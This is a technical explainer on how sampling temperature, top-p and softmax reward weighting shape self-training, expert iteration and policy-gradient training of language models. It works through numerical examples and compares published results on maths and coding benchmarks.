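Suppose an answer starts with a choice between two approaches, followed by 20 routine steps. At T = 1, the model gets each routine step right 99.9% of the time. It picks the right approach 90% of the time on an easy question and 1% of the time on a hard one. The table shows what happens at other temperatures if each step has only one wrong alternative.

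| T | Pass rate, easy question | Pass rate, hard question | Average over both, 1 sample | Average over both, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.01% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 44.6% | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 66.6% | 3.7% | 35.1% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 4.9% | 22.6% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 58.2% |

For a single question, the best temperature T is the one with the highest pass rate, regardless of the number of samples K. K affects the best T only when the same T is used for a set of questions. With one sample per question, most successes come from easy questions, which favour a low T. With 16, the easy questions are nearly certain to get a correct answer anyway, so the best T depends mostly on the hard ones, which may favour a higher T. A model may therefore need a higher T for collecting training data than for answering users.

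Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point, so quality usually collapses at a lower temperature than in this example.

The best T also changes as training proceeds. Meta's researchers found this in 2023 while training the chat version of Llama 2. They sampled up to 100 answers per prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest reward-model score among them. After reinforcement learning, the best T for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, and they concluded that T needs readjusting as the model changes. Training had probably concentrated the model on fewer answers, so it needed a higher T to produce the same variety.

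### How a low temperature sharpens the model

Supervised fine-tuning normally calculates an answer's probability at T = 1, whatever temperature produced the answer. If the model wrote its answers at another T, fine-tuning fits a tilt of that altered distribution:

target(y|x) ∝ π_T(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)

Here π_T is the model as sampled at temperature T. If all rewards are equal, the exponential cancels and the target is simply π_T.

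Suppose a question has two one-token answers, A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%, and both receive the same reward. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so A makes up 69% of the samples. A model that fits these samples exactly writes A 69% of the time at T = 1. Sampling from that model at T = 0.5 raises A to 84% in the second round and 96% in the third. Since the rewards are equal, this drift comes entirely from the temperature. At T = 0.7 it is slower, and A reaches 77% after three rounds.

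Sharpening can outweigh the reward. Suppose that the only correct answer has a probability of 10%, a single wrong answer has the other 90%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and τ = 0.5. With samples at T = 1, one round raises the correct answer to 45%. With samples at T = 0.5, it falls to 8% and keeps falling in later rounds. At T = 0.5 and this τ, a correct answer gains only if it starts above about 12%. Deleting wrong answers prevents this loss, but sharpening still shifts probability from rare correct answers to common ones.

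Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, prove a general version of this for models trained on their own outputs without rewards. They sharpen the distribution over whole outputs by raising every probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling. Training on samples from this sharpened distribution initially moves the model in a direction that lowers its Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. If the model is a normal distribution and α = 2, the samples have half the model's variance, so each round of exact fitting halves the variance.

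A high temperature makes a model's samples more varied. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) uses this to restore variety to a model that reinforcement learning has narrowed, by training the model towards its own distribution at a higher temperature. Temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 all raised its entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, to almost the same level. But on a base model that had not been narrowed, the same procedure kept raising entropy and training became unstable.

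*SCOPE-RL* (2025) found a similar pattern during reinforcement learning. Reinforcing correct answers raised entropy if they were sampled at a high T, but worsened its decline if they were sampled at a low T. Raising T for all answers did not stop the decline, because penalising wrong answers sampled at a high T lowered entropy. Expert iteration does not penalise wrong answers, so a high T should do more to preserve variety.

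### Top-p sampling also sharpens

Setting T to 1 is not enough to keep the answers diverse if the sampler also discards unlikely tokens. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own answers to 3,000 questions, with no rewards or filtering. They used T = 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and two passes over the data, the same settings as Auto-CEI. After four rounds, the entropy of the answers had fallen by 60%.

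With top-p at 0.95, the sampler always picks the most likely token if that token has a probability of at least 95%. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so sharpening in one round led to more in the next. Turning top-p off raised the share of entropy kept per round from 80% to 86%, and training for one pass instead of two raised it to 94%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, though Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once.

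Auto-CEI probably drifts less, because it draws 16 answers per question and restarts from the base model each round. Sampling at T = 1 without top-p removes the bias in the expected update, but the answers can still become less varied by chance, as *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows for repeated self-distillation.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

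For answers longer than one token, sampling at T = 0.5 is not the same as squaring the probability of each whole answer. The sampler rescales the probabilities at every token, so an answer of n tokens has probability

π_T(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

where Z_t is the sum of every possible token's probability at position t, each raised to the power 1/T. Sharpening whole answers instead divides by one constant that is the same for every answer. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the two agree only if the product of the Z terms is the same for every answer, which is rarely true.

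When T is below 1, Z_t is close to 1 where the model is nearly sure of the next token and smaller where it is unsure. Dividing by a small Z_t raises the answer's probability, so compared with whole-answer sharpening, sampling at a low T favours answers that pass through uncertain points. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) argues that whole-answer sharpening suits reasoning better because it favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

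*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example. Answers whose first token leaves the next one uncertain make up 21.3% of samples when the probabilities of whole answers are squared, but 30.8% when T = 0.5. These figures fit a model that starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, then makes a 90/10 choice after A and an even choice after B. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the first token's probabilities without regard to what follows, so B's share is 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 30.8%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers lowers B's share to 21.3%, because the two answers beginning with B have a probability of 20% each, while the most likely answer beginning with A has 54%.

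### Correcting for the temperature

An importance weight can remove the effect of T by multiplying each answer's usual weight by the ratio of its original probability to its probability when sampled:

w_i ∝ exp(r_i/τ) × π(y_i|x) / π_T(y_i|x)

In the example with one-token answers, A makes up 69% of samples at T = 0.5 instead of 60%, so its ratio is 0.87, and B's is 1.30. Multiplying each answer's share of the samples by its ratio restores the original 60% and 40%. When the aim is to sharpen whole answers, the ratio is instead the product of the Z terms, and *Power-SMC* (2026) applies such a correction token by token as the model writes.

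The correction works badly for long answers because the ratio is a product over all their tokens. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the logarithm of the ratio. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is then about one for every 22,000 answers, so a few answers would dominate the training set.

A simpler solution is to divide the logits by the same T during training. The fine-tuned model then matches the samples when it runs at T, and if all rewards are equal, an exact fit leaves the model unchanged. The reinforcement learning methods below also calculate probabilities at the sampling temperature.

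### Learning the temperature during training

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, adjust the temperature T automatically during training. Their method, TAMPO, picks one of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 for each training step. It then calculates, without extra sampling, how likely each sampled answer would have been at all ten temperatures. Temperatures that make well-rewarded answers more likely are chosen more often in later steps, and those that favour poor answers are chosen less often. In their run, T settled near 1.3 after a short warm-up and then gradually fell.

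A single T still applies the same randomness to every part of an answer. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network, trained on the same rewards as the model, that reads the model's internal state before each token and either keeps T or sets it to a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. This method, IntroLLM, learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. Its average T rose, fell and rose again over the training run, so the two methods do not give one schedule that others could copy.

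*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes temperatures within each group of answers. For every question, the model writes one answer at T = 0.3 and three at T = 1.2. TGRL compares the rewards of all four but trains the model only on the three high-temperature answers. If the low-temperature answer is wrong and two of the other three are right, the advantages of those three are 1, 1 and −1, so on balance training favours the more exploratory answers. TGRL also gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two temperatures.

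The table compares each method with the best fixed temperature its developers tried. All results use GRPO, and each score is an average over several maths benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Best fixed T | Accuracy at that T | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMPO | 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 42.6% | 44.5% |
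| IntroLLM | 1.7 billion | 1.2 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| IntroLLM | 4 billion | 1.2 | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| TGRL | 14 billion | 1.2 | 67.0% | 69.4% |
| TGRL | 32 billion | 1.2 | 66.2% | 70.2% |

The TAMPO result is fragile. One of its five benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points. With other parameter settings, TAMPO averaged between 40.9% and 43.6%, and several of these averages were below the best fixed temperature's score. When Zhou and colleagues tested TAMPO, it scored about a point below a fixed T of 1.2 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points below it on the larger one. Lin and colleagues found that TAMPO scored a point higher than GRPO.

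IntroLLM's advantage is larger with several attempts. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its average pass@8 was 73.5%, compared with 68.4% for the best fixed temperature, though much of that gap comes from five problems in two small benchmarks. IntroLLM also adjusted T during the tests, so part of the gain may come from better sampling at test time rather than better training.

TGRL's gains are the largest, but only a small part of them comes from raising the temperature alone. Raising T from 0.3 to 1.2 for all four answers improved accuracy by 0.5 points on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger. Grouping the temperatures added another 1.2 and 1.6 points, and weighting the tokens added a further 1.2 and 2.4.

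Softmax resampling could use the mixture of temperatures directly, for example by drawing 12 of 16 answers at a high T and the rest at a low one. TGRL's comparison between the two groups would be harder to carry over, because fine-tuning on kept answers does not lower any answer's probability. Nobody seems to have tested either idea with expert iteration.

### Does random wording lead to different approaches?

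Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (*DORA Explorer*, 2026) argue that more random tokens do not necessarily mean more exploration, since a higher T may only reword the same action or produce an invalid one. Their alternative, DORA, asks the model to list 20 possible actions at once, removes those already tried in the same situation, and samples from the rest according to the likelihood and coherence the model assigns them.

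One test, which involved no training, used TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Llama-3.1 8B scored 39.4% at temperature T = 0, 14.3% at T = 1, zero at T = 1.5 and 44.7% with DORA. A 22-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 60.2% at T = 0, 5.8% at T = 1 and 73.6% with DORA.

Temperature helped more in their simpler experiment. The model had 500 chances to press one of five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Llama pressed the best button 10% of the time at T = 0, 13% at T = 1 and 68% at T = 1.5, close to DORA's 70%. This makes sense because the choice of button depends on very few tokens, so a random token can change the action itself.

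The game scores are also a strict test of whether a high T helps training, because a bad move lowers the final score, while expert iteration can discard a bad answer, wasting only the computation used to generate it. Training depends more on how many questions get at least one good answer and whether the model improves by learning from those answers.

Gurung and colleagues collected 1,833 programming problems that their model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, then drew four new samples for each. Ordinary sampling solved 42 of the problems, and raising the temperature to 1.5 increased this to 60. A method called GROOT solved 155. It has the model draw up a tree of possible approaches and write a solution for each of several different paths through it, which takes an extra planning call per problem. Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5 would need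 26 samples per problem to match GROOT. But they assume that the number of problems solved grows in proportion to the number of samples, and a curve through their results for 4 and 64 samples suggests about 17.

They then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions from each method and tested it on hard problems from two other benchmarks. Training on ordinary samples left pass@64 unchanged at 5.2%. It rose to 8.0% with samples at T = 1.5 and to 15.5% with GROOT. Taking 64 training samples per problem at T = 1.5 instead of four gave 7.9%, so more random samples did not match GROOT.

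Training only on GROOT's incorrect solutions gave a pass@64 of 12.8%, better than training on correct solutions from ordinary sampling at either temperature. Expert iteration usually deletes incorrect answers or gives them very little weight, so on hard problems it may be discarding much of what the model could learn about which approaches to try. Correct answers still worked better than incorrect ones when both sets were varied, and combining GROOT with a higher T sometimes helped further.

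## How does softmax resampling relate to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and policy gradients?

In softmax resampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and policy gradients, the model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training gives each answer a weight. RFT gives equal weight to the answers it keeps and no weight to the rest. A policy gradient gives good answers positive weights and bad ones negative weights. Softmax resampling gives every answer a positive weight. At a low reward temperature τ, the softmax weights become the same as RFT's. At a high τ, they become the same as a policy gradient's once the average softmax weight is subtracted from each.

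### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling means accepting each answer independently with the probability given earlier, exp((r − r_max)/τ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In language-model training, the term usually means simply sampling a batch of answers and keeping the correct ones or the best few. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out this difference in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* and use the statistical version.

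Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same problem, and each program's reward is the share of tests it passes. The table shows how each procedure uses them at τ = 0.5.

| | Passes all tests | Passes half | Passes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Programs written | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of accepting each program | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| Average number accepted | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
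| Average number in eight softmax redraws | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Number kept by RFT | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Statistical rejection sampling and softmax resampling both favour programs in proportion to exp(r/τ). But statistical rejection sampling keeps each program at most once, and 3.3 of the eight on average, while softmax resampling always returns eight, with repeats. Both sometimes keep the half-working programs, which RFT discards.

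If rewards are only 0 or 1, the two meanings of "rejection sampling" become the same as τ approaches 0, because in that limit the sampler accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. *BRiTE* (2025) traces rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) to a version of expectation-maximisation that uses statistical rejection sampling in the expectation step.

### Accepting answers singly or choosing from a group

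Statistical rejection sampling matches the tilted distribution exactly because it accepts or rejects each answer independently of the others. A softmax divides each answer's exp(r/τ) by a total that includes that term, so a high-reward answer raises its own divisor. Good answers therefore appear less often than in the tilted distribution, especially when groups are small. In the earlier example with a 20% pass rate, the tilted distribution at τ = 0.5 is correct 65% of the time. A softmax draw is correct 45% of the time with 4 answers to choose from, 60% with 16 and 64% with 64.

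*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same draw as a way to answer users. The model writes n answers, a softmax over their rewards picks one, and no training follows. As τ approaches 0, this becomes best-of-n sampling, which always returns the answer with the highest reward. The paper proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the softmax draw is at most

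sinh²(1/(2τ)) / n

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. With 16 answers the limit is 0.09 at τ = 0.5 but 344 at τ = 0.1, so it guarantees almost nothing at low temperatures. It is also very cautious. In the 20% example the actual divergence is about 0.004 at τ = 0.5 and 0.03 at τ = 0.1. The paper argues that the divergence cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n, but in this example, at τ = 0.5, going from 16 answers to 64 cuts it by a factor of more than ten.

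Fine-tuning on softmax redraws trains a model to do in one attempt what soft best-of-n does with n. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model will answer afterwards. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) left the model unchanged and trained a small linear function to predict each answer's value from the model's internal activations, then used a softmax over these predictions to choose among sampled answers. On short programming problems, this worked better than fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, and the function took only seconds to train, but every question required many samples.

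Li and colleagues describe softmax resampling as an approximation to statistical rejection sampling that uses a fixed number of samples. It takes a predictable amount of computation, and the model can write all the samples in parallel, whereas the exact method may need many draws before it accepts one. The average number of draws the exact method needs is M divided by the mean of exp(r/τ), where M is an upper limit on exp(r/τ). Li and colleagues give the average as M, which is too high unless that mean is 1. In the 20% example, the correct average is 3.2 draws instead of 7.4.

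The exact method also requires knowing the maximum reward, r_max. A maths checker's reward is never more than 1, but a learned reward model may have no known maximum. Liu and colleagues estimate r_max from 64 sampled answers, so their method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

### How the published methods differ

Early methods differ mainly in how many answers they draw, which ones they keep, and whether each round continues training the latest model or restarts from the original. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) contrast STaR and RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. STaR generates one answer per question by always choosing the most likely token, retries hard questions with a hint, and restarts from the original model in each round. RAFT samples several answers per question, keeps those with the highest reward, and continues training the latest model.

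The name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) comes from a 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes that study as a single round of expert iteration on GSM8K with models of several sizes. The smaller models improved substantially, and the larger ones improved less.

Liu and colleagues' method, RSO, draws 64 answers from a fine-tuned model and accepts 8 different ones. An 11-billion-parameter reward model then compares the accepted answers in pairs, and the 770-million-parameter language model trains to prefer the better answer in each pair. RSO uses statistical rejection sampling to choose its data, but it does not imitate the answers as SFT does. The reward model agreed with human judgements on only 73% of summaries and 70% of assistant replies in its validation data, which is a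 good reason not to keep only the top-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues recommend a low τ only when the reward model is accurate.

| Method | Answers drawn per question | Answers kept | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus a retry with a hint | Correct ones | Original, each round |
| RAFT | Several | Those with the highest reward | Latest |
| Havrilla and colleagues | 96 | All different correct ones | Original, each round |
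| RSO | 64 | 8, by statistical rejection sampling | Fine-tuned model, on pairs |
| Soft best-of-n | n | 1, by softmax | None |
| Auto-CEI | 16 | Softmax redraws plus originals, minus wrong ones | Original, each round |

The methods also balance easy and hard questions differently, which the table doesn't show. If RFT keeps every correct answer, most training examples come from easy questions, whereas low-temperature softmax resampling takes the same number of examples from every question with a correct answer. ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions per problem, which reduces the imbalance toward easy questions but doesn't remove it.

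The unbalanced version of RFT is a policy gradient method. Summing the gradient of log π(y|x) over all correct answers among K samples gives, on average, K times the gradient of the pass rate p. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 computes the same gradient. The two methods differ only after the first update, when RFT continues training on the old answers. Low-temperature softmax resampling instead approximately follows the gradient of log p.

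### From softmax weights to advantages

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting the best answers and applying a policy gradient are two limits of the same softmax weights, w_i.

At a low softmax temperature τ, the answers with the highest reward share all the weight. This is the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), except when every answer to a question is wrong. In that case, RFT discards the question, while the softmax gives all the wrong answers equal weight.

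At high τ, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ. Substituting this into the softmax formula gives

w_i ≈ 1/K + (r_i − r̄) / (Kτ)

where r̄ is the group's average reward. The first term is the same for every answer. Subtracting it, which is called centring, and multiplying by Kτ leaves r_i − r̄. That is the basic policy-gradient advantage, and RLOO's version, which compares each reward with the average of the others, is the same number multiplied by K/(K − 1).

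The eight programs from earlier have an average reward of 0.375. The table shows each softmax weight multiplied by 8, so the average weight is 1.

| | Passes all tests | Passes half | Passes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × 8, τ = 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weight × 8, τ = 0.5 | 2.44 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Weight × 8, τ = 10 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Previous row minus 1, multiplied by τ | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
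| Reward minus average | 0.63 | 0.13 | −0.38 |

The last two rows nearly agree, as the proof implies. The row above them shows that raising τ is not enough to turn expert iteration into a useful policy gradient, because without centring, fine-tuning at τ = 10 gives the failed programs almost as much weight as the working ones. The weights can also be centred at low temperatures, and SoftmaxGRPO's advantages are centred softmax weights multiplied by K.

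### What negative weights add

Centring does not change the average direction of the first update. If training raised the log-probability of every sampled answer by the same amount, the changes would cancel on average, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. The changes do not cancel exactly in any one batch, so centring removes noise from this update.

The difference grows as training continues on the same answers. With positive weights, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for the sampled answers match their weights, so training has a natural stopping point. Negative weights provide no such point, because every halving of a bad answer's probability improves the objective by the same amount, whether from 10% to 5% or from 5% to 2.5%. Sin and colleagues therefore limit how much their policy-gradient model can change before it samples new answers.

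Making a wrong answer less likely with a negative weight also frees probability for all other answers, and some of it can go to correct answers that the model did not sample. SFT takes probability from those unsampled answers, along with all the others, when it makes one correct answer more likely. Negative weights should therefore help a model keep more than one approach, although most of the freed probability goes to answers that are already likely.

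### A direct comparison of the two kinds of weight

Sin and colleagues tested both kinds of weight on agents that have to gather evidence before answering. In one task, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object and should name a cup only when the evidence leaves one possibility. Untrained models often guess too soon. During training, a simulator calculates the exact probability of each possible answer from what the agent has seen, and the reward depends on whether the agent's next action makes sense given those probabilities. If two cups are still possible, the reward is about 0 for lifting one of them and about −7.4 for naming one, even if the guess is correct.

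At each point in a game, the agent writes a group of possible next turns. The policy-gradient learner weights each turn by its reward minus the average reward of the others. The other learner, called EM, samples 32 turns using softmax weights at τ = 1 and fine-tunes on them, so it is a form of softmax resampling. With these rewards, τ = 1 is a low temperature, since a premature guess gets about 1/1,700 of the weight of a sensible action. A further rule gives such guesses no weight.

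The team trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on three benchmarks. Across the nine combinations, policy gradient raised accuracy over the untrained models by an average of 17.1 percentage points, while EM raised it by 10.4, and policy gradient did better in eight of the nine. However, the runs also differed in ways other than how they weighted the sampled answers.

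| | Policy gradient | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in the main comparison | 42.7% | 36.0% |
| Average accuracy with the same reward | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| Turns used per update | about 1,300 | about 300 |
| GPU-hours, Qwen3.5-4B | 74.2 | 29.7 |
| GPU-hours, Qwen3-VL-4B | 30.7 | 13.6 |
| GPU-hours, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.2 | 15.0 |

The EM runs had an additional reward for correctly stating which answers were still possible. It did not help, and adding it to the policy-gradient runs removed almost two-thirds of their lead over EM. With the same reward, policy gradient was ahead in six of the nine combinations and EM in three. One of the six, the 8-billion-parameter model on simulated kitchen tasks, had a gap of 10.8 points, and without it the average lead would be about 1.4 points. Repeated policy-gradient runs with small changes to the settings differed by up to 4 points, so a 1.4-point lead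 could be due to chance.

The main policy-gradient runs on the two Qwen3-VL models also used four times as many game situations as the EM runs. This probably helped, since cutting the number to EM's level lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by about 5 points on each of the two benchmarks it had not trained on. Nobody ran EM with the larger set or for as many GPU-hours, so the experiment does not show which method performs better with the same data and compute.

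The choice of reward had a much larger effect than either of these differences. GRPO, which uses similar group-based weights, left average accuracy 1 point below that of the untrained models when only correct final answers were rewarded. Many groups contained no correct answers, so every answer in them had the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. This seldom happened with the simulator's reward.

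### How much training on correct answers alone can achieve

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with policy gradients on maths problems, tuning each method's batch sizes and learning rate separately. In every iteration, the model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems and then trained on them. The scores below are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

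| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and limits how far each update can change the model. Iterative DPO is DPO with new pairs of answers drawn from the model as it improves.

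RAFT++ is RAFT with two additions from PPO. The first multiplies each token's update by the ratio between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. The second, called clipping, stops the update when that ratio passes a limit. With both, RAFT++ comes within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model, although it still trains only on correct answers. Most of RAFT's 4-point deficit therefore came from how it handled several updates on the same batch, rather than from the lack of negative examples. Without clipping, the ratio gave worse results than plain RAFT.

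These figures come from the June 2025 revision. The first version, from April, gave the Qwen model 49.9% with RAFT, 52.5% with RAFT++, 51.8% with PPO and 53.9% with GRPO. Tuning the settings raised all four scores and reduced GRPO's lead over RAFT++ from 1.4 points to 0.2, so gaps of a point or two between such methods may only reflect differences in tuning.

The learning curves differ more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Meanwhile, the entropy of the RAFT++ model's answers fell much faster than GRPO's and then stayed low. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on correct answers quickly narrows the range of solutions the model tries, and that negative examples help preserve that range. Changing the clipping limit to keep entropy higher also improved RAFT++ late in training, which supports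 their explanation.

### Questions with no correct answer

Negative examples can also do harm. On the Llama model, REINFORCE scored 3.4 points below RAFT++, even though it trained on wrong answers as well as correct ones. It used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline, so when all four answers to a question were wrong, the update made all of them less likely and had no correct answer to reinforce. Removing these questions improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, while removing questions with four correct answers made little difference. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds and matches GRPO while staying closer to the starting model.

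GRPO automatically filters out questions whose sampled answers are all wrong, because subtracting the average reward gives each of those answers an advantage of zero. Xiong and colleagues believe this is the main reason GRPO outperforms REINFORCE. But when they subtracted the average reward in REINFORCE, which filters out the same questions, it did not earn higher rewards than the basic version. It also drifted further from the starting model, so instability may have hidden the benefit of filtering, but filtering is probably not the whole explanation.

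In softmax resampling, Auto-CEI's deletion of wrong answers takes care of these questions. Centring the weights would also work.

### An earlier win for expert iteration

In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues found instead that expert iteration did slightly better than PPO when they trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K. In each round of expert iteration, they sampled 96 answers per question, removed the wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The smaller model's accuracy was 41% after SFT on the supplied solutions, 46% after the best version of PPO and 48.5% after two rounds of expert iteration. For the larger model, the figures were 48%, 51% and 53%.

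The result depended on the starting point and the task. Without the supplied solutions, PPO scored one point higher than expert iteration on GSM8K for both model sizes. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% to PPO's 44% with the smaller model, and 69% to 52% with the larger.

The models' pass@96 rose early in training and then levelled off. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 80% after expert iteration and 79% after the best PPO run. Full SFT gave 72%, but stopping SFT halfway gave 76%. Expert iteration and PPO therefore mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored far beyond what the model knew from earlier training, which would explain why PPO's greater complexity brought little benefit.

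The comparison was uneven. Expert iteration sampled about ten times as many answers, although both methods took about a day because PPO's memory use slowed it down. PPO also trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0. In the GSM8K runs without supplied solutions, cutting expert iteration's samples from 96 to 4 per question brought its total down to PPO's level and lowered its accuracy by a few points.

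### Why the verdicts differ

The 2024 and 2025 results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration only with PPO and a method that trains on answers labelled good or bad. In the 2025 experiments, PPO again did not clearly win, since plain RAFT came within 0.2 points of it on the Qwen model and within one point on the Llama model. GRPO did better than RAFT, but Havrilla and colleagues had not tested it.

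The length of training also matters. Expert iteration's accuracy on GSM8K levelled off after two rounds when it started from SFT, and the PPO runs peaked early too. Methods that learn quickly from correct answers have an advantage in short runs, and RAFT++ would also have beaten GRPO if training had stopped at around 100 iterations. On harder problems and in longer runs, the loss of variety has more time to limit a model's improvement.

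RAFT++ also has shorter rounds than Auto-CEI. It drew new answers after every 1,024 problems, while Auto-CEI does so only after going through the whole training set. RAFT++'s near-tie with GRPO is therefore evidence about positive-only training with fresh samples and clipping, neither of which Auto-CEI has. Plain RAFT is closer to Auto-CEI, though it still samples far more often.

There is less evidence on larger models. In *AUXSPEC*, reinforcement learning improved a 27-billion-parameter model's formal specifications much more than the preceding expert iteration had. But *AUXSPEC* did not include a run that continued expert iteration with the same extra computation, so part of the improvement may come from additional training of any kind.

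## Why does exploration fade over repeated rounds?

Exploration fades mainly because each round trains the model only on answers it sampled. If a sample misses an uncommon kind of correct solution, fine-tuning raises the probability of other answers and lowers the probability of that solution, so the next sample is less likely to contain it. This loss comes from small samples and imperfect fitting, and reweighting the model's full distribution exactly by reward would not cause it.

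### Losing a solution by chance

If a kind of solution makes up a share q of the model's answers, the probability that it appears in none of K independent samples is (1 − q)^K. For q = 5%, this probability is 44% with 16 samples and 4% with 64. Softmax resampling can also lose it, because drawing with replacement can skip an answer that the model did write. With 16 equally weighted answers and 16 redraws, the chance that this kind of solution is missing from the training set rises from 44% to 59%.

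Suppose one kind of solution makes up 5% of the model's samples, and fine-tuning without it halves its share to 2.5%. The next 16 samples then have a 67% chance of not including it. In other rounds the solution is overrepresented and its share grows. If the model fits each training set exactly, the gains and losses cancel on average, but a share that reaches zero cannot recover. After enough rounds, only one kind of solution is left. Biologists call the same process in small populations genetic drift.

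The speed of the loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let V be the chance that two answers from the model use different methods. Assume that every answer is correct, that the method has no effect on the score, and that the model fits its training set exactly. Two new answers copy the same training example with probability 1/R, where R is the number of redraws. Two different examples can still be copies of one sampled answer, with probability Σ w_i², which is 1 divided by the effective sample size (ESS). On average, therefore,

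V_new = V × (1 − 1/R) × (1 − 1/ESS)

If the model starts by using algebra 75% of the time and a diagram 25% of the time, V is 37.5%. The table shows how V falls.

| Training set in each round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sampled answers, no redrawing | 30.9% | 27.2% | 19.7% |
| 16 redraws, equal weights | 25.5% | 19.7% | 10.3% |
| 16 redraws, effective sample size of 4 | 13.0% | 6.4% | 1.1% |

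The last row shows that when rewards are graded, a low reward temperature τ can put most of the weight on a few answers. Lowering τ does not have this effect when rewards are 0 or 1, but answers to hard questions still lose variety quickly because only a few correct ones share the weight.

Auto-CEI slows the fall in V by adding the original answers to the resampled ones. With equal weights, V falls by about 8% per round instead of 12%.

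Training on thousands of questions at once also helps preserve variety. If diagrams disappear from one question's data but remain in the data for others, the model may keep using them. Methods that suit only a few questions are the most likely to disappear.

### Repetition, easy questions and shared strategies

Repeated answers encourage overfitting. When the training set contains 15 copies of one solution, the model can lower its loss by memorising the wording, which makes it less likely to solve the problem in other ways.

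Easy questions also reduce exploration because they supply a growing share of the data. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on MATH, with 8 answers per problem and 20 passes over the data. The share of training devoted to problems where at least 7 of the 8 answers were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose further, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new MATH problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

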